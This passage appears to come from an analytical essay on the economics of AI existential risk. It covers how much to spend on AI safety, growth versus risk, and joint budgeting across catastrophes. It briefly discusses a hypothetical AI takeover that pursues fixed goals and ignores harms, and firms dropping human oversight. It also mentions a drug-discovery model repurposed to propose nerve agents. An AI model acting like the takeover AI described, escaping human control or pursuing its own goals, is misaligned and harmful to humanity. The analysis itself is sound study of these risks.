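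The risk might even rise during a pause. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms kept improving, the end of the pause could bring a sudden leap in AI that was more dangerous than steady progress. In that case k would be negative, and waiting would both postpone AI's benefits and increase the danger. Anyone who argues for a delay because extinction is irreversible therefore also has to explain what would make AI safer during the delay.

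## Can the lower tail be cut without losing the upper one?

The usual proposal for making AI safer is research, which costs money. The extinction cutoffs were based on a fixed risk, so a planner could only accept or reject it. If spending can lower the risk, the planner also has to decide how much to spend on safety.

Going ahead with AI has an expected welfare of (1 − δ) · W₁. Lowering δ by one percentage point adds 1% of W₁. For a society that will go ahead anyway, that is worth any cost K, measured in welfare, as long as

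K < 0.01 · W₁

Only survivors get the benefits of AI, so the larger those benefits are, the more valuable it is to improve the chance of survival. If AI made the future ten times as valuable, each percentage point of survival probability would also be worth ten times as much. A large upside therefore makes a planner more willing to accept some risk of catastrophe, and also more willing to spend money to reduce that risk.

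Cutting the risk by a percentage point is worth less to a society that would otherwise refuse AI. A planner with gamma at 2 values ordinary life at 6 a year and unlimited riches at 7, and refuses AI at a 20% risk. The planner would still refuse if the risk were cut to 15%, because launching would be worth only 0.85 · 7 = 5.95. Cutting it to 10% raises the value of launching to 6.3, which is 0.3 more than refusing.

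### Jones's safety budget

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive whatever anyone does. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and until then people divide their income between consumption and safety. If they spend a share s of income on safety, the risk is

δ(s) = δ₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · e^(−as)]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and a measures how well the money works. People should spend until the last dollar is worth as much in lives saved as in consumption, which Jones writes as

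s / (1 − s) = η · δ · V

where η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year make V about 180. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

For his main estimate, Jones sets the risk without spending at 1% and assumes that money can remove half of it. He also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He sets gamma at 2 and gives future generations no weight. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The budget would rise from 15.8% to 20.2% if AI's benefits made survivors' lives worth $15 million, or to 29.5% if one future generation counted.

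Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These budgets look far too high for the risks he assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, yet Jones estimates that removing all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' GDP. The March 2025 version seems to weigh the value of a whole life against one year of lost consumption, although people would give up that consumption every year for ten years. The table keeps his other assumptions but counts all ten years of lost consumption.

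| Risk without spending | Budget with one year's cost | Budget with ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

By this calculation, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Jones mentions a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who shares their view could still justify a very large budget, although the researchers weren't estimating the risk over a single decade.

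The upper tail can also justify a large budget. If AI made survival ten times as valuable, a 1% risk would justify spending 15.8% of GDP, even with all ten years counted. Much longer lives might make survival that valuable. With gamma at 2, unlimited riches could not, because they raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth.

The case for a smaller programme is far less fragile. Spending 0.1% of America's GDP would cost about $85 per person a year, or $850 over ten years. At $10 million a life, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 10,000. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, less than a five-hundredth of the programme's yearly cost. The figure is old, but Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than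 anything we're spending now".

None of this requires concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive today, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. But such analysis can't provide an estimate of how much safety the next billion dollars would buy, and Jones's values for η and φ are guesses.

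### Paying to remove an acceptable risk

Growiec and Prettner ask how much of their consumption people would give up, every year forever, to turn a risky AI takeover into a certainly good one. With log utility, giving up a share s of consumption lowers each year's welfare by −log(1 − s). If w is average yearly welfare after a good takeover, with later years discounted, then removing an immediate extinction risk of p is worth p · w a year. Setting the two equal gives

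s = 1 − e^(−p · w)

With 30% growth and 3% discounting, w is 20.8 in their calculation. The planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption to remove a 10% risk, but would accept a risk of up to 45% if the only alternative were forgoing the takeover.

These two attitudes are consistent, because both come from the very high value of growth at 30% a year. At that rate consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so a planner who gives up seven-eighths of it is always about seven years behind. That is a small loss compared with a 10% chance of losing everything. With growth of only 5%, the planner would give up 71%.

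The payment also depends much less than the tolerable risk does on the consumption level at which life becomes worth living. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's earlier work, the planner would pay 80% of consumption under log utility and 88% with gamma at 2. Taken literally, the 88% payment would initially leave people with 12% of today's consumption, less than the one-seventh needed for life to be worth living under the formula.

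Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests in AI safety on a "colossal" scale. Their figures alone don't establish this, because they measure the most it would be worth paying for a guarantee against catastrophe, which nobody can offer. Someone might be willing to give up most of their income to cure a fatal disease and still be right to spend nothing on a treatment that doesn't work.

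### Growth that pays for safety

Richer societies can afford to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this to argue that faster growth can lower the total risk of extinction even while it raises the risk today.

Suppose first that nothing is spent on safety and that each level of technology carries a certain yearly danger. The total danger is the sum, over all levels, of the yearly danger times the years spent at that level. Moving faster shortens the time at every level and so reduces the total, provided that the total is finite. Staying at one level forever makes catastrophe certain, even if the yearly danger there is small.

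This gives no reason to expect the danger ever to fade, so they add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The yearly danger is proportional to

A^m · x^n

Early on, people are poor and the planner sacrifices nothing, so the danger rises with technology. Later the planner holds back more and more, and the danger falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Long-run survival is possible in this model only if

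- n is greater than m, so that a society that keeps its consumption constant can use new technology to become safer
- gamma is greater than 1, so that extra consumption loses its value fast enough for the planner to keep shifting resources to safety.

They also assume that n is above 1, so each further sacrifice adds less safety than the last. With gamma at 1 or below, catastrophe is certain in the end, because consumption stays too valuable for the planner to give up enough of it. The ceiling on welfare that makes a planner reluctant to gamble on growth therefore also makes growth safe.

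In their main example, gamma is 1.5, technology grows at 2% a year and the danger today is 0.1% a year. The danger peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving permanently. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would immediately raise the yearly danger to about 0.12%, but it would also raise the chance of permanent survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small, and the parameters are illustrative.

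The result requires all technologies to speed up together, and an AI boom might speed up some more than others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates. If it accelerates enough, the chance of permanent survival falls from a positive number to zero.

It also matters whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each invention carries the same one-time risk whenever it arrives, inventing it sooner doesn't change total risk, but stopping invention altogether would lower it. Launching the first superintelligent system looks more like this case. In a revision with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, though growing faster than that would add risk.

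Growiec and Prettner show what happens when danger rises with consumption and nobody pays to reduce it. They imagine an AI that has taken over with fixed goals and ignores the side effects of growth. If the yearly danger is ε times the logarithm of consumption, starting from zero, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is

√(π / (2 · ε · g))

With ε at 0.001, growth of 5% a year gives 177 years and growth of 30% gives 72. Eventual extinction is certain in this model at either rate, but faster growth brings it sooner. Even if the yearly risk is capped, the planner with log utility would accept a cap no higher than 1.7% a year, given 30% growth and 3% discounting.

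The two papers therefore disagree more about who is in charge than about growth. Growiec and Prettner expect that if the AI can correct its goals, danger will rise and then fall, as it does under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner. But real governments may not act like that planner. In an online discussion of an early version of the model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter pointed out that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. According to the forum post *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early version treated consumption as the source of risks that technology probably causes. The 2024 version makes danger depend directly on technology, which answers Thorstad's objection but not the commenter's point about rivalry.

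### How far can the tails come apart?

Growiec and Prettner link the two tails closely, because they expect explosive growth only after an AI takeover. If people stay in charge, they expect growth to be faster but not explosive.

How much people would lose by stopping there depends on gamma. Suppose the full benefit of AI is 10% growth and halved death rates, as in Jones's earlier model, and that safer, more limited AI could deliver only part of it. The table applies his formula to three such cases.

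| What limited AI delivers | Share of the full gain, gamma = 1 | Share of the full gain, gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5% a year | 15% | 8% |
| Halved death rates | 28% | 85% |
| Both | 55% | 95% |

With gamma at 2, medicine alone provides most of the prize, and having it as a safe alternative lowers the risk worth taking for the rest. A planner would accept a 29% risk of extinction for the full prize if there were no other option, but only 1.5% if the gains in the last row were already safely available. Under log utility, which puts no ceiling on welfare, the acceptable risk falls from 59% to 26%, so the planner still has a strong reason to want the more dangerous system.

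Some medical AI already works without general intelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and it can't make or carry out plans. But doubling lifespans would require slowing ageing, and nobody knows whether specialised tools like this could do that.

AI's medical benefits are harder to separate from the risk of misuse than from the risk of an AI takeover. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues modified a program that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it would seek them out. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and designing a poison is only one step towards using it. Jones raises the larger worry that AI systems as good as the best biochemists could design a virus far worse than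 smallpox.

Staged deployment would let people collect some benefits while keeping control. Growiec and Prettner doubt that this control could last, because firms that keep people involved in decisions would lose to firms that don't. Their prediction assumes competition without enforced limits, so it would be weaker if rules applied to every firm. But rules would not help much if one uncontrolled system were enough to cause a catastrophe.

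Safety research can speed up AI development. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings to make a language model more helpful and truthful. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had not been trained this way. The method improved the model's behavior and also made it a better product. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests correlate strongly with models' general ability, so some apparent progress on safety may just be progress in general ability.

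Such research can still be worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 20%, and another year of waiting would lower it to 18%. A discovery that leads firms to launch a year earlier would make people safer if it lowered the risk to 15%, but less safe if it lowered the risk only to 19%.

### Why large risks need a joint budget

AI is one of several dangers, and the sums involved are too large to value each danger separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one on its own would be worth the cost.

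Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* illustrates the reason with two possible accidents. A person would pay 40% of their income to prevent either one, and each costs 35% to prevent. Judged separately, both seem worth preventing. But after paying to prevent the first, the person is poorer and would pay only 33% to prevent the second, so the best choice is to prevent just one. City AM's *Avoiding armageddon* explains that this matters for projects that are large relative to the economy, and that governments can still judge small ones individually.

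The values of removing separate risks can't be added together. In Growiec and Prettner's figures, removing one 10% risk is worth 87.5% of consumption. By the same formula, removing two such risks is worth 98%, rather than the 175% that adding them would give.

Martin and Pindyck's 2015 paper covers catastrophes that destroy consumption. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, avoiding a given percentage loss of consumption is worth the same share of income to a rich society as to a poor one, so the framework leaves out any gain in safety from growth. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes That Kill* adds deaths to the framework. When catastrophes can kill everyone, preventing one makes it more valuable to prevent another. If a pandemic has a 50% chance of killing everyone, cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point is worth only half as much as it would be without the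 pandemic risk.

Martin and Pindyck write about catastrophes, but similar reasoning applies to favourable shocks. A hypothetical society faces a 20% risk of extinction and, if it survives, will have welfare of 6 a year. One programme would halve the risk, and another would bring unlimited wealth, which raises welfare to 7 a year when gamma is 2.

| Programme | Expected welfare | Gain |
|---|---|---|
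| Neither | 4.8 | – |
| Safety only | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Riches only | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Both | 6.3 | 1.5 |

Safety and riches together are worth more than the sum of their separate gains, because safety lets more people live to enjoy the riches. This holds only if pursuing riches adds no danger of its own. If it pushed the risk from 10% back up to 23%, expected welfare would fall to 5.4, the same as with safety alone.
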